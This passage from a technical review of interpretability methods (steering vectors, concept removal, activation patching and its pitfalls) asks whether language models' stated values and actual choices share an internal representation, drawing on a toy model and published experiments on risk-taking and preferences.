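| Grammatical role | mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Grammatical role | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

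A probe could identify the ends of phrases with 83 percent accuracy, yet removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. In terms of the four claims, the property was decodable at that layer, but the model apparently did not use it there. By contrast, removing part-of-speech information hurt performance far more than removing information at random.

The re-run shows why the random comparison is essential. Removing random directions did even more damage than removing the targeted ones, so the drop to 8.7 percent does not show that BERT needs grammatical roles. BERT's activations have only 768 coordinates, so 779 removals, even overlapping ones, leave very little of the activations intact. Random removal did more damage for two of the three properties that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal always did more damage than random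 removal.

As a further check, Elazar and colleagues supplied the deleted property again as an explicit label and retrained the output step. If accuracy returns, the missing property can account for the loss. They also found that later layers can rebuild what an earlier layer has lost. After they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on the later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. This is a good reason to remove a direction at every layer, as Kocielnik and colleagues do.

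Even a thorough removal can mislead about sharing. In the toy model, removing the direction $(1, 0.9)$ leaves

$$\tilde{h}_1 = \frac{0.9\,(0.9h_1 - h_2)}{1.81} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde{h}_2 = -\frac{0.9h_1 - h_2}{1.81}$$

The quantity $0.9h_1 - h_2$ has variance $0.81 + 1 - 1.62 = 0.19$, so the two coordinates keep 4.7 and 5.8 percent of their original variance.

| Direction removed from the activations | Variance left in statements, both versions | Variance left in choices, SHARED | Variance left in choices, SEPARATE |
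|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.9)$ | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Removing the difference-in-means direction makes both the self-report and behaviour scores collapse, whether or not they share a variable. With perfect measurements, the remaining 5 percent would still distinguish SHARED from SEPARATE, because the two scores then rise and fall together in SHARED and move in opposite directions in SEPARATE. Ordinary noise would easily hide that pattern. Removing $(1, 0)$ gives a clear answer, but a researcher who already knew this was the right direction would have little need for the experiment.

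### Steering risk-taking in four models

Kocielnik and colleagues gave two tasks to four chat models whose weights are public: Ministral 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the Columbia Card Task, the prompt gives the number of loss cards among 32 face-down cards, the amount won for each gain card and the amount lost for a loss card. The model then outputs the number of cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and its money is lost. The model outputs its number of pumps in advance.

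The researchers measured self-report with two questionnaires. In the first, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do 30 risky things, such as bungee jumping or betting a day's income on a horse race. The second was a 44-item inventory of the Big Five personality traits, which does not mention risk. The researchers calculated a risk score from it by adding openness and extraversion and subtracting conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, a pattern that earlier research had found in people who take risks.

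They sampled no text. Each score came from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. For the card task it was

$$\log P(\text{more than 16 cards}) - \log P(\text{16 cards or fewer})$$

and the questionnaires compared high ratings with low ones in the same way. In the balloon task this meant working with only about 4 percent of the probability, because the models rarely began their reply with a bare number.

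The nine ways of building a vector fell into four families. *Task instructions* contrasted orders or intentions to take risks in the task with ones to avoid them. *Own choices* contrasted card boards, or their balloon equivalents, where the model itself would go far with ones where it would stop early. *Risk descriptions* contrasted a person who seeks thrills or gambles with one who doesn't. *Big Five profiles* contrasted broad personalities without mentioning risk.

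As a control, the researchers steered each model with eight random directions. They divided every swing by the standard deviation of the swings that the random directions produced for the same model and outcome, and counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations in the intended direction. Each cell in the table shows the average result for one method, model, and task or questionnaire across 20 variations in persona, steered layers and wording.

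| Source of the vector | Behaviour: cells above the threshold | Behaviour: median swing | Self-report: cells above the threshold | Self-report: median swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on the Big Five |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | few | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 31 of 40, with the profiles | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 31 of 40, with the descriptions | 8.9 |

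Vectors from descriptions of a person changed how the models described themselves in most cases, but their effect on behaviour did not pass the threshold in any of 40 cells. Vectors from the models' own choices mostly changed behaviour rather than self-descriptions. Behaviour on these tasks could be changed, so unresponsive tasks don't explain why the description vectors failed to change it.

An effect can exist without passing the threshold. The median swing for the risk descriptions was 0.7, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 1.1, which is compatible with a slight push towards risk. Stronger steering did not produce a reliable effect. At doses up to eight times the standard one, the average behavioural swing of the description and profile vectors stayed between 0 and 1.3, in units of random vectors at the same dose. A few cells crossed the threshold at high doses, and some of Qwen's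 card choices became more cautious.

The methods ranked in a similar order when the models received the same descriptions in system prompts. Prompts moved answers about eleven times as far as standard steering, in log-odds, and still affected self-report much more than behaviour. So the pattern isn't specific to steering, or caused by steering being weak. Prompts did shift the balance somewhat towards behaviour in every family, which fits the idea that a model partly treats a description as an instruction.

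The own-choice vectors had strong effects on the task they were built from, but on average they kept only 7 percent of their effect (interval 3 to 13) on the other task. One vector built from balloon decisions moved balloon decisions by 1.63 log-odds and card decisions by 0.03. In people, the two tasks seem to involve the same disposition, since both require deciding how far to pursue a reward that one might lose. If a general risk-taking variable in the models drove both kinds of decision, we would expect much more transfer.

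### What the effects depended on

Only task instructions moved both self-report and behaviour, which made them the best candidate for a shared disposition. To check whether surface features explained this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve *shortcut directions*. Seven targeted the tasks and came from contrasts with no mention of risk. Some of these contrasts concerned quantity, such as an instruction to always turn over many cards, or to choose a large number when asked how many copies to print. Others concerned bare numerals, or task words with the number held constant. The other five directions targeted the questionnaires. They covered the format of a rating scale and agreement with questionnaire items and similar statements, some of which describe risky activities.

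Several of these worked as steering vectors. The "many cards" direction moved card choices by 2.9 log-odds, compared with 1.9 for the direction from a direct order to take risks. The control, which changed only the task words and kept 12 objects on both sides of the contrast, had no effect.

The researchers then removed all twelve directions from the steering vectors. The task-instruction vectors kept 32 percent of their behavioural effect (interval 18 to 47), and the own-choice vectors kept 74 percent. The three families that moved self-report kept about two-thirds of their effect on it. The 32 percent figure depends on the averaging method, and dividing the mean effect after removal by the mean effect before it gives 14 percent. Either way, the remaining behavioural effect of the task-instruction vectors did not exceed the threshold at any dose.

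Quantity accounted for most of the loss, but a defender of a shared disposition could object that a vector for boldness in this task might legitimately contain "many cards". Taking more risk in the card task means turning over more cards, so a bolder model would have to name a larger number. Removing the quantity component could therefore delete part of the behaviour under study along with the confound. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended policy. Asking how many cards to leave face down would help separate boldness from quantity, because the bolder answer would then be the smaller number.

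The removals also show that an effect may need little geometric overlap. Removing about 5 percent of the length of a task-instruction vector reduced its effect by 59 percent. A direction can therefore account for most of a vector's effect even when its cosine with that vector looks negligible, and the length left after a removal is a poor guide to how much of the effect remains.

Removing families one at a time can also be misleading. The risk descriptions kept 72 percent of their self-report effect on average when the researchers removed one of the other self-report families, but only 7 percent when they removed all of the others at once. Apparently, the remaining families could make up for the loss of any single one.

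### Pushing reports and choices in opposite directions

If one vector moves choices and another moves self-reports, a combination of the two should control both. Kocielnik and colleagues took a behaviour vector $B$ and a self-report vector $S$, both of length 1, and formed

$$v = \mathrm{normalise}\big[(1 - \beta)\,B + s\,\beta\,S\big]$$

where $\beta$ ran from 0.3 to 0.7 and $s$ was $+1$ or $-1$. With $s = +1$ the parts push towards risk, or away from it, together. With $s = -1$ they push in opposite directions.

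Combinations with matching signs moved self-report and behaviour in the same direction in 91 percent of cases. When the researchers flipped the sign of $S$, the two moved in opposite directions in 77 percent of cases (69 to 89 percent depending on the model). A steered model could report more caution while taking more risk about as easily as the reverse. These figures exclude DOSPERT for Qwen and OLMo, where the self-report vectors did not push the ratings towards risk. Including those cases lowers the overall rate of opposite movement to 70.5 percent.

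The toy model shows why this matters. Adding $\alpha(1, -1)$ raises the statement score by $2\alpha$, while the choice score changes by

$$+2\alpha \ \text{ in SHARED} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -2\alpha \ \text{ in SEPARATE}$$

Both scores of SHARED depend on $h_1$ alone, so no vector can move them in opposite directions. Kocielnik and colleagues simulated the corresponding case for their models, in which $B$ and $S$ push along the same direction. As $\beta$ increases, both channels stay together and reverse at 0.5. Most of the real models' results did not follow this pattern.

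However, the combinations add less evidence than one might infer from the percentages. If $B$ mostly moves choices, $S$ mostly moves self-reports, and their effects roughly add up, then $B - S$ will move choices and self-reports in opposite directions. The experiment confirmed that the effects roughly add up. There were also traces of a connection between choices and self-reports, but it was too weak to prevent them from separating. Separation was harder to produce with behaviour vectors that also pushed self-reports in the same direction, and it was hardest in Ministral.

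The questionnaires and tasks ran in separate conversations, with the same vector added each time, so no model described itself as cautious and then gambled within one conversation. If both had been in the same conversation, the model's questionnaire answers could have influenced its later choice, as they do when a questionnaire stays in the context.

### The inference to separate mechanisms

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the gap between self-report and behaviour lies in how the models represent them, because largely separate steering directions change each one. There is good evidence that a single direction does not control both, at least at the layers they steered. This evidence does not establish whether the models compute statements and choices through separate mechanisms.

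Low cosines between the vectors don't answer it, because very different vectors can have the same effect. The researchers themselves cite a search that found hundreds of nearly perpendicular directions producing a single behaviour. The selective effects are better evidence, but one common variable could still lie behind them. Suppose SEPARATE has a later layer with a single variable $z$ that takes its value from a different place in each context:

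$$z = \begin{cases} h_1 & \text{when the prompt is a questionnaire} \\ h_2 & \text{when the prompt is a task} \end{cases}$$

Both outputs then equal $2z$. Adding $(1, 0)$ moves only statements, adding $(0, 1)$ moves only choices, and adding $(1, -1)$ moves the two in opposite directions. Steering at the earlier layer would therefore give exactly the results of SEPARATE, even though $z$ is a shared representation by the definition given at the start, since both contexts set it and both outputs depend on it.

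Removal from the hidden states can detect such a variable because it also affects the layers after the injection. These are the proportions of each steering effect that remained after each of the two kinds of removal.

| Steering effect | Directions removed | Removed from the vector | Removed from the hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions on behaviour | own choices | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices on behaviour | task instructions | 92% | 40% |
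| Risk descriptions on self-report | other self-report families, one at a time | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles on self-report | other self-report families, one at a time | 76% | 32% |
| Task instructions on self-report | own choices | 102% | 29% |

The losses in the last column are much larger, so vectors that looked independent where the researchers injected them relied on some of the same directions later in the model. The first four rows compare families that move the same channel, so they show sharing only within behaviour or within self-report. The last row compares across the two channels. Removing directions derived only from the models' decisions eliminated 71 percent of an effect on questionnaires, even though the vector did not depend on those directions where it was injected. Kocielnik and colleagues report this dependence but decline to interpret it.

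Another experiment supports their caution. When they removed the twelve shortcut directions from the hidden states, self-report steering stopped working for nearly every vector, with a median of −11 percent of the effect remaining. Removing twelve random directions left 99 percent. But removing the shortcuts also changed the ratings of unsteered models. The shortcuts include number words and rating formats, which a model may need to produce any numerical answer. Steering may therefore have stopped working because the removal disrupted the model's ability to give ratings.

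The same could be true of the cross-channel loss, since both tasks and both questionnaires require a number. The variable $z$ might represent appetite for risk or the size of the number the model is about to output. A variable for number size would meet the definition of a shared variable without being a disposition. Removing own-choice directions while the model rates statements about something like the lengths of rivers could help distinguish the two. If steering also stops changing those ratings, the lost component has little to do with risk.

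Another reason for doubt is that the vectors may not represent risk-taking in either channel. The own-choice vectors come from comparing different boards. A board on which the model turns over many cards is likely to have few loss cards or large gains, so the vector may represent "this board is safe" more than "take risks". If so, adding it would make the model turn over more cards without making it more willing to take risks. That would also explain why the vector had no effect on the balloon task or the questionnaires. A better comparison would keep the board the same and contrast runs in which the model chose differently.

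On the self-report side, the worry is a general tendency to give high ratings. DOSPERT has no reversed items, so any such tendency raises its score. The researchers expect it to cancel out in the Big Five inventory, where 16 of the 44 items are reversed, but those items are unevenly spread. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of a high rating by 1 on every item. Openness, with two reversed items out of ten, rises by $(8 - 2)/10 = 0.6$. Extraversion and neuroticism rise by 0.25, and agreeableness and conscientiousness by 0.11. The risk score changes by

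$$0.6 + 0.25 - 0.11 - 0.11 - 0.25 = 0.38$$

so a model that merely agreed more would appear to have become more of a risk-taker. It would also show a rise on all five traits, with openness rising most. Kocielnik and colleagues observed that very pattern with one of their risk descriptions, which raised conscientiousness when it should have lowered it, and they say that a Big Five profile had a similar effect.

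The removed shortcuts included agreement with questionnaire items, and about two-thirds of the self-report effect remained. General agreement is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But to the extent that trait vectors work by raising ratings, we would not expect them to affect card choices, and the absence of that effect is little evidence about whether a real disposition would affect them.

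The design also has no vectors built from the model's own ratings to compare with the own-choice vectors. Three families come from text that the researchers wrote or prompted, and the own-choice family comes from the model's decisions. The natural counterpart to an own-choice vector would contrast runs in which the model rated itself as bold with runs in which it rated itself as cautious.

### From risk-taking to values

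Kocielnik and colleagues chose risk-taking partly because it is where earlier studies had most consistently failed to find a link between what models report and what they do. Risk-taking is therefore useful for studying why such a gap arises, but poorly suited to estimating how common these gaps are. People show a similar gap. In a large study that the researchers cite, behavioural risk tasks correlate weakly with questionnaires and even with each other. A value such as Benevolence might be more or less consistent across situations than risk-taking, and a result for risk-taking can't show which.

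The researchers tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured behaviour from single decisions. Larger models may connect self-report and behaviour differently. Kocielnik and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning a model on risky choices led it to describe itself as risk-seeking. After that training, there must be some route from behaviour to self-description, even if steering an ordinary model with fixed vectors doesn't reveal it.

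The procedure is the part of the risk study that carries over most directly to values. For Power, a researcher could build one vector from a model's own ratings of being in charge and another from its choices on a fixed set of budget dilemmas, then test how each vector affects both ratings and choices. The researcher should reverse half the questionnaire items and counterbalance the order of the plans. If each vector changed only the measure it was built from, that would be much stronger evidence against a single direction for stated and enacted Power than the risk study can offer. If both vectors changed both measures, correlated variables could still be responsible, as they are in SEPARATE.

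## Activation patching between statement and decision contexts

The risk study tested only the vectors that the researchers thought of adding, and another vector might have changed self-report and behaviour together. Activation patching leaves less to the researchers' choice because it takes activations that the model computed while answering a question about its values and copies them into its processing of a decision. If the decision then follows the transplanted value, the computation that produces the decision responds to something in the activations from the statement prompt.

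*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with landmarks. A researcher stores one component's activation while a model reads a *donor* prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and inserts it while the model reads a *recipient* prompt, "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component plays a part in recalling where landmarks are.

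To swap only the part along one direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher computes

$$\tilde{h}_{\text{recipient}} = h_{\text{recipient}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h_{\text{recipient}})\,v$$

With a donor at $(3, 1)$, a recipient at $(0, 2)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the result is $(3, 2)$. The same subtraction and addition work for a subspace of several directions.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues call such swaps *interchange interventions* and use them to test a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small causal model. For Power, it might have a single variable that the prompt sets, a rating that rises with this variable, and a choice that depends on both the variable and the figures in the budget plans. The causal model predicts what each output should be if the variable took its value from a different prompt. The researcher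 then makes the corresponding swap in the network. The share of network outputs that match the predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a score of 100 percent would make the causal model a faithful explanation for the swaps tested, but that real results usually fall short. They cite about 85 percent for a simple reasoning task.

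### Setting up the swap

A test of whether stated and enacted Power share a variable could run as follows:

1. *Write matched prompts.* Two statement prompts describe a business partner in the same words except for one sentence, which says either that she likes to run things herself or that she likes to run them jointly. Both ask her how much it matters to be in charge. Two decision prompts use the same descriptions but ask her to pick a budget plan.
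2. *Locate the variable.* Swap activations between the two decision prompts, at different layers and token positions, and look for a subspace that makes the choice follow the donor. Do the same between the two statement prompts.
3. *Swap across contexts.* Fix the layer, position and subspace. Patch from each statement prompt into a neutral decision prompt, which leaves out the sentence about Power, and record the choice.
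4. *Reverse the swap.* Patch from each decision prompt into a neutral statement prompt and record the rating.

The prompts used for patching have to differ, because a model computes the same activation at the last token every time it reads the same text. Its sampled answers may vary, but only after that token. Changing one sentence that describes a character keeps everything else equal, but the experiment then studies that character's values. To study the default assistant's own values, a researcher could compare subjects on which its ratings differ, such as being in charge of a budget and being in charge of a party, but those prompts differ in more than the value. *Knowing But Not Doing* includes short portraits of people, which the model rates for how well they fit it, and scenarios that call for a choice. These could supply the statement and decision prompts, but someone would still have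 to match them by subject.

The second step matters because a network has no obvious part to swap. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several kinds of feature at once, while whole layers are too coarse a unit and some representations may span more than one layer. Researchers therefore often search for a subspace instead. In *distributed alignment search*, or DAS, gradient descent adjusts a direction until patches along it change the output as the causal model predicts.

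Swapping the whole activation would also transfer information about the questionnaire along with the value. If the patch is at the last token of a late layer, the model might reply "5" to a question about budget plans.

### Measuring the effect

Let $C$ be the log-odds that the model chooses the plan that gives one partner control. The effect of patching from statements to decisions is then

$$E = \frac{C(\text{after a pro-Power patch}) - C(\text{after a contra-Power patch})}{C(\text{natural pro-Power decision}) - C(\text{natural contra-Power decision})}$$

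The denominator is how much changing the one sentence shifts $C$ in ordinary decisions. Suppose $C$ is 1.5 with the pro-Power sentence and −0.5 with the other, a difference of 2. If patches into the neutral prompt give 0.9 and 0.1, the effect is $0.8 / 2 = 0.4$, so the patched state reproduces 40 percent of the natural difference. The reverse swap uses ratings instead of choices.

Subtracting one patch's result from the other's removes any disturbance that both patches cause. If inserting any questionnaire activation raises $C$ by 0.3, the extra 0.3 appears in both terms of the numerator and cancels.

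But a ratio can make a weak result look strong. Wu and colleagues criticise a similar measure with an example in which a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025. The log-odds fall by half, but the model still prefers the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their ratio because several components often contribute to one signal. A component that shifts the log-odds halfway may never flip an answer alone, while three of them together would. Both points are sound, so a study should report the numerator and the share of choices that flip as well as the ratio. It should also drop prompts on which the natural difference is close to zero.

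### Patching the toy model

In the two-coordinate model, let every pro-Power prompt produce the activation $(1, 0.9)$, whether it asks for a statement or a decision, and let every contra-Power prompt produce $(-1, -0.9)$. The neutral recipient is at $(0, 0)$. The natural choice scores are then 2 and −2 in SHARED, and 1.8 and −1.8 in SEPARATE, where choices depend on $h_2$. The table shows the effect $E$ of each patch.

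| Part patched | SHARED, statement to decision | SHARED, decision to statement | SEPARATE, statement to decision | SEPARATE, decision to statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $h_2$ only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Along $(1, 0.9)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Patching the whole activation shifts the choice in both versions because the patch includes $h_2$. Patching $h_1$ alone shifts the choice only in SHARED. Patching along the difference-in-means direction distinguishes the two versions no better than patching the whole activation, even though it changes only one direction and uses only activation values that occur naturally.

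The last column shows why running the swap in only one direction can mislead. In SEPARATE, moving $h_1$ from a decision into a statement has the full effect, because decision prompts raise both $h_1$ and $h_2$, even though no choice depends on $h_1$. A researcher who ran only this swap would wrongly conclude that the two contexts share a variable. If swapping the same subspace has an effect in both directions, both outputs must depend on something in it.

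Prompts in which a person's words and actions conflict would also help. One example is a prompt about a founder who insists that he hates being in charge but takes over every meeting. If separate variables exist, such a prompt could give them different values. Suppose the researcher finds statement prompts that produce $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Patching the whole activation into a decision then has an effect of 1 in SHARED and 0 in SEPARATE. But patching along $(1, 0.9)$ has an effect of 0.55 in both, because this direction mixes the two coordinates again.

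In the toy model, either the right component or the right prompts would be enough, but a real experiment needs both. Without prompts that separate correlated features, a researcher is unlikely to find $h_1$ among thousands of dimensions, and unless the patch is limited to the right component, it also carries over the questionnaire's format.

The effect of patching also depends on the layer. In the variant of SEPARATE described earlier, a later variable $z$ takes its value from $h_1$ in questionnaires and from $h_2$ in tasks. Patching $h_1$ at the early layer leaves choices unchanged, but patching $z$ from the original statement prompts has an effect of $4/3.6 = 1.11$. The effect exceeds 1 because those statements push $z$ to 1, while natural decisions push it only to 0.9. A null result at one layer is therefore no evidence about later layers.

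### Controls for the cross-context patch

Even a well-placed subspace may carry something other than Power. Each of these patches changes one part of the design:

| Patch | What it tests | Expected result if the subspace carries Power |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to decision, and statement to statement | whether the chosen place carries the value at all | large |
| Pro-Power statement in other words | dependence on particular words | about as large as the main effect |
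| Same words, another value, such as being "in charge" of keeping everyone safe | vocabulary | much smaller |
| Unrelated value, such as Stimulation | general endorsement, or a tendency to answer high | near zero |
| Same value, changed persona | whether the variable belongs to one character | about as large, if the characters share it |
| Random subspace of the same size | disruption | near zero |

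The same-context patch is the baseline for the other patches, because a subspace at one layer will seldom carry the whole of a value. If patching from one decision to another has an effect of 0.5 and patching from a statement to a decision has an effect of 0.4, the statement's state works 80 percent as well as a decision's. But if the patch for Stimulation also moves choices towards the power-seeking plan by 0.3, only 0.1 of the 0.4 is specific to Power.

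An unrelated value is a better control than an opposed one such as Universalism, because Schwartz's circle predicts that patching in an opposed value will push the choice the other way. An opposed value would still be a useful extra test for general agreement.

Personas make patching results harder to interpret. The preference vector in Gemma controlled choices under several prompted personas, but nobody knows whether a Power variable would. If patches from a ruthless negotiator don't change a cautious accountant's choices, the two characters may use different variables, or the accountant's other traits may outweigh the patch. Patching between decisions by the two characters would help distinguish these explanations.

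### What different results would mean

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Both cross-context swaps work and the controls behave as expected | statements and decisions share a variable in that subspace |
| Same-context swaps work, cross-context swaps do not | separate variables there, though a later layer may combine them |
| Only one cross-context swap works | both prompts set a feature on which just one output depends |
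| An unrelated value works equally well | the patch carries endorsement or the size of the coming number |
| Swaps work only within one persona | the variable belongs to a character |
| Same-context swaps fail | the patch is in the wrong place, so sharing remains open |

Intermediate results are more likely than any of these pure cases. A cross-context effect half as large as the same-context effect would suggest that some of what drives the choice also drives the rating, and that the rest is specific to decisions.

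The design also helps test the other explanations for the gap between what models say and do. If the cross-context swaps work well but ratings still predict choices poorly, the results fit the *different readout* account. If ratings and choices start to agree once the prompts match, the original gap was at least partly an elicitation artefact, regardless of the patching results.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

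Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace, like steering, can take effect through a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$ and computes $h = (x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which always equals $x$. The network therefore passes $x$ to the output only through the third coordinate. The first coordinate has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would change the output if it were set to another value.

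Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third coordinate would give the same output, but here the third coordinate hasn't changed. The patch converts the difference between the two runs along the first coordinate into movement along the dormant second coordinate.

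Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same phenomenon in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a prompt in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the correct continuation is "Mary". The model uses information about which name came first to complete the prompt. They used DAS to look for a direction carrying this information in the MLP block of layer 8 and in the residual stream after that layer. They then measured how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one, in log-odds. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the wrong name leads on average after patching.

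| What they patched | Reduction in the lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, inert part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, inert part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing everything in the MLP had no useful effect, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half the lead. Most of that reduction disappeared when Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that cannot influence the MLP's output. Such parts are common because 3,072 numbers feed into an output of 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on it. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they argue that patches there are less prone to the problem.

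Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along inert dimensions, so a good direction can have a large inert part. They apply the test to the third coordinate of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider sound. The part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

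That calculation depends on the vector's length, which is 0.45. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and then the output does reach 5. The active part of $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ points the same way, so the test gives 5 for both directions and doesn't distinguish the sound one from the suspect one. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in such a small network, because rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions' roles. The GPT-2 results are more informative, although Wu and colleagues regard a direction that flips only 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find any structure.

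The useful evidence for shared values is the contrast between patching the whole MLP and patching one direction inside it. Besides a dormant pathway, Makelov and colleagues mention the possibility, which they find unlikely, that two parts of the MLP both carry the information and normally cancel out. In either case, the model's ordinary answers don't depend on what the MLP contributes, so the direction would not meet the definition of a shared representation. A patching study should therefore report swaps of both the whole component and the subspace, preferably between two decision prompts, since they have the same format.

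Wu and colleagues also object that Makelov and colleagues, in their study of factual recall, learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may encode only "give the donor's answer". A subspace learned from one questionnaire item and one budget dilemma would have the same problem. Like a probe, such a subspace needs many training examples and a test on held-out items and dilemmas.

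### Flexible maps and backup components

DAS looks for a linear subspace, but interchange interventions don't require one. A researcher could instead use a large neural network to map activations to the variable in the causal model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that placing no limit on such *alignment maps* is too permissive, because any neural network can then be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

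SEPARATE shows how this could produce false evidence of sharing. If the map defines Power as $h_1$ in questionnaires and $h_2$ in decisions, then copying "Power" from a statement into a decision means copying $h_1$ into $h_2$. The choice changes accordingly, with an effect of 1.11, as it did for the variable $z$. Unlike $z$, which was part of the network, this "Power" is two unrelated coordinates joined by the researcher's map.

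Requiring one linear map for both contexts rules out this trick. Fitting the map on swaps within one context and freezing it before testing it across contexts is safer still. However, a model might represent a value nonlinearly, and a linear map would then miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy once nonlinear maps are allowed. A positive result should therefore come with a description of what the map could do, and ideally with a score for the same kind of map on a variable that the two contexts are known not to share.

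Like removal, patching can miss a variable that the model uses if the model also holds the same information elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on a related problem, backup components, which are usually inactive but take over when an experimenter disables another part. Either problem would make the measured effect too small. Patching several layers and positions at once reduces this risk, but it also copies more information about the donor's wording and format.

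### How close existing experiments come

A limited search of papers from September 2025 onwards found no study that patches value content between questionnaires and decisions, though one may well exist. The closest was *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, which patches value directions within models and between models of compatible architecture. Donor and recipient answer the same set of items, so the experiment tests whether different models use similar directions. The comparison between models uses only 8 items for one value dimension and 9 for the other, so a single changed answer shifts the result by 11 to 12 percentage points.

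Gilg and colleagues patched activations from one decision to another. They gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the token that ends the user's message from one order to the other. If Gemma preferred the task in slot A, the donor activation came from a prompt with that task in slot B. Patching all layers changed the choice in 56.9 percent of 9,611 cases. Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, changed the choice in more than half the cases from layer 28 to layer 34, and failed again from layer 35. Probes could still predict preferences from the later layers, so the information remained there after it had stopped influencing the choice.

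A follow-up on 200 prompts looked at what the patch carried:

| Recipient prompt | Choices that flipped |
|---|---|
| Same two tasks, in the other order | 84% |
| Same tasks, labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 75% |
| Two unrelated tasks | 31% |

The donor did not contain the unrelated tasks, so the 31 percent probably reflects a signal to pick whatever is in a certain slot. The rest seems to require the preferred task to be present. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but suggest that the model has already made a choice by the end of the message and stored it at that token.

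This complicates patching between statements and decisions. A patch from a late layer of a questionnaire run may carry a finished answer, such as "choose the highest rating", instead of the value behind it. Counterbalanced plans and reversed questionnaire items would expose such a signal here too. An earlier layer may be a better place to look, because steering on the tasks' own tokens worked best at layer 23, which is earlier than the layers where patches at the final token had any effect.

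### Changing the hidden state behind a fixed text

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, came closer to separating a state from the words that usually accompany it. They studied *valence*, how good or bad a state is, in seven open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Without any steering, each model wrote short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0, visiting each six times.

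The researchers then had the model reread the finished conversation. While it read the turns about one zone, they steered it by adding a valence vector, built from passages about states such as contentment and dread. They switched the steering off before asking which zone the model would continue in. Because the text was identical in every condition, the only remaining trace of the steering was in the *KV cache*, the vectors that a transformer stores for each earlier token and uses when processing later ones.

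Their outcome was

$$\Delta m = \big(\log p_S - \log p_U\big)_{\text{steered cache}} - \big(\log p_S - \log p_U\big)_{\text{unsteered cache}}$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of naming the steered zone and $p_U$ that of naming the other. In one session the steered zone's lead rose from 1.78 to 3.53, an effect of 1.75. Positive steering moved choices towards the zone and negative steering moved them away, in proportion to the dose. The effect was robust in five of the seven models. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B were the exceptions.

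Several checks suggest that the effect is not just disruption. When the question was which zone to *avoid*, the effect reversed in every model that had shown one. It would not have reversed if steering simply made the models name the steered zone. In the five models, vectors for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow had smaller effects than the valence vector. Most models could still recall the passages accurately, although Mistral, one of the five, recalled them less accurately under strong steering.

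The full doses were 15 to 70 percent of the typical size of an activation, compared with at most 6 percent in Gilg and colleagues' main steering experiment. Doses this large may produce states that no text would produce. However, the effect was still detectable at one thirty-second of the full strength in the three models where Berg and Kaiser tested this.

They also traced the effect through the training of one model, OLMo 2 32B. The valence vector from the base model, before any assistant training, had a cosine of 0.995 with the vector from the finished model. But the hidden state had almost no influence on the base model's choices. That influence emerged mainly during *direct preference optimisation*, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The direction barely changed while choices came to depend on it, which is another reason not to infer a shared representation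 from a high cosine.

#### Whose state the model acts on

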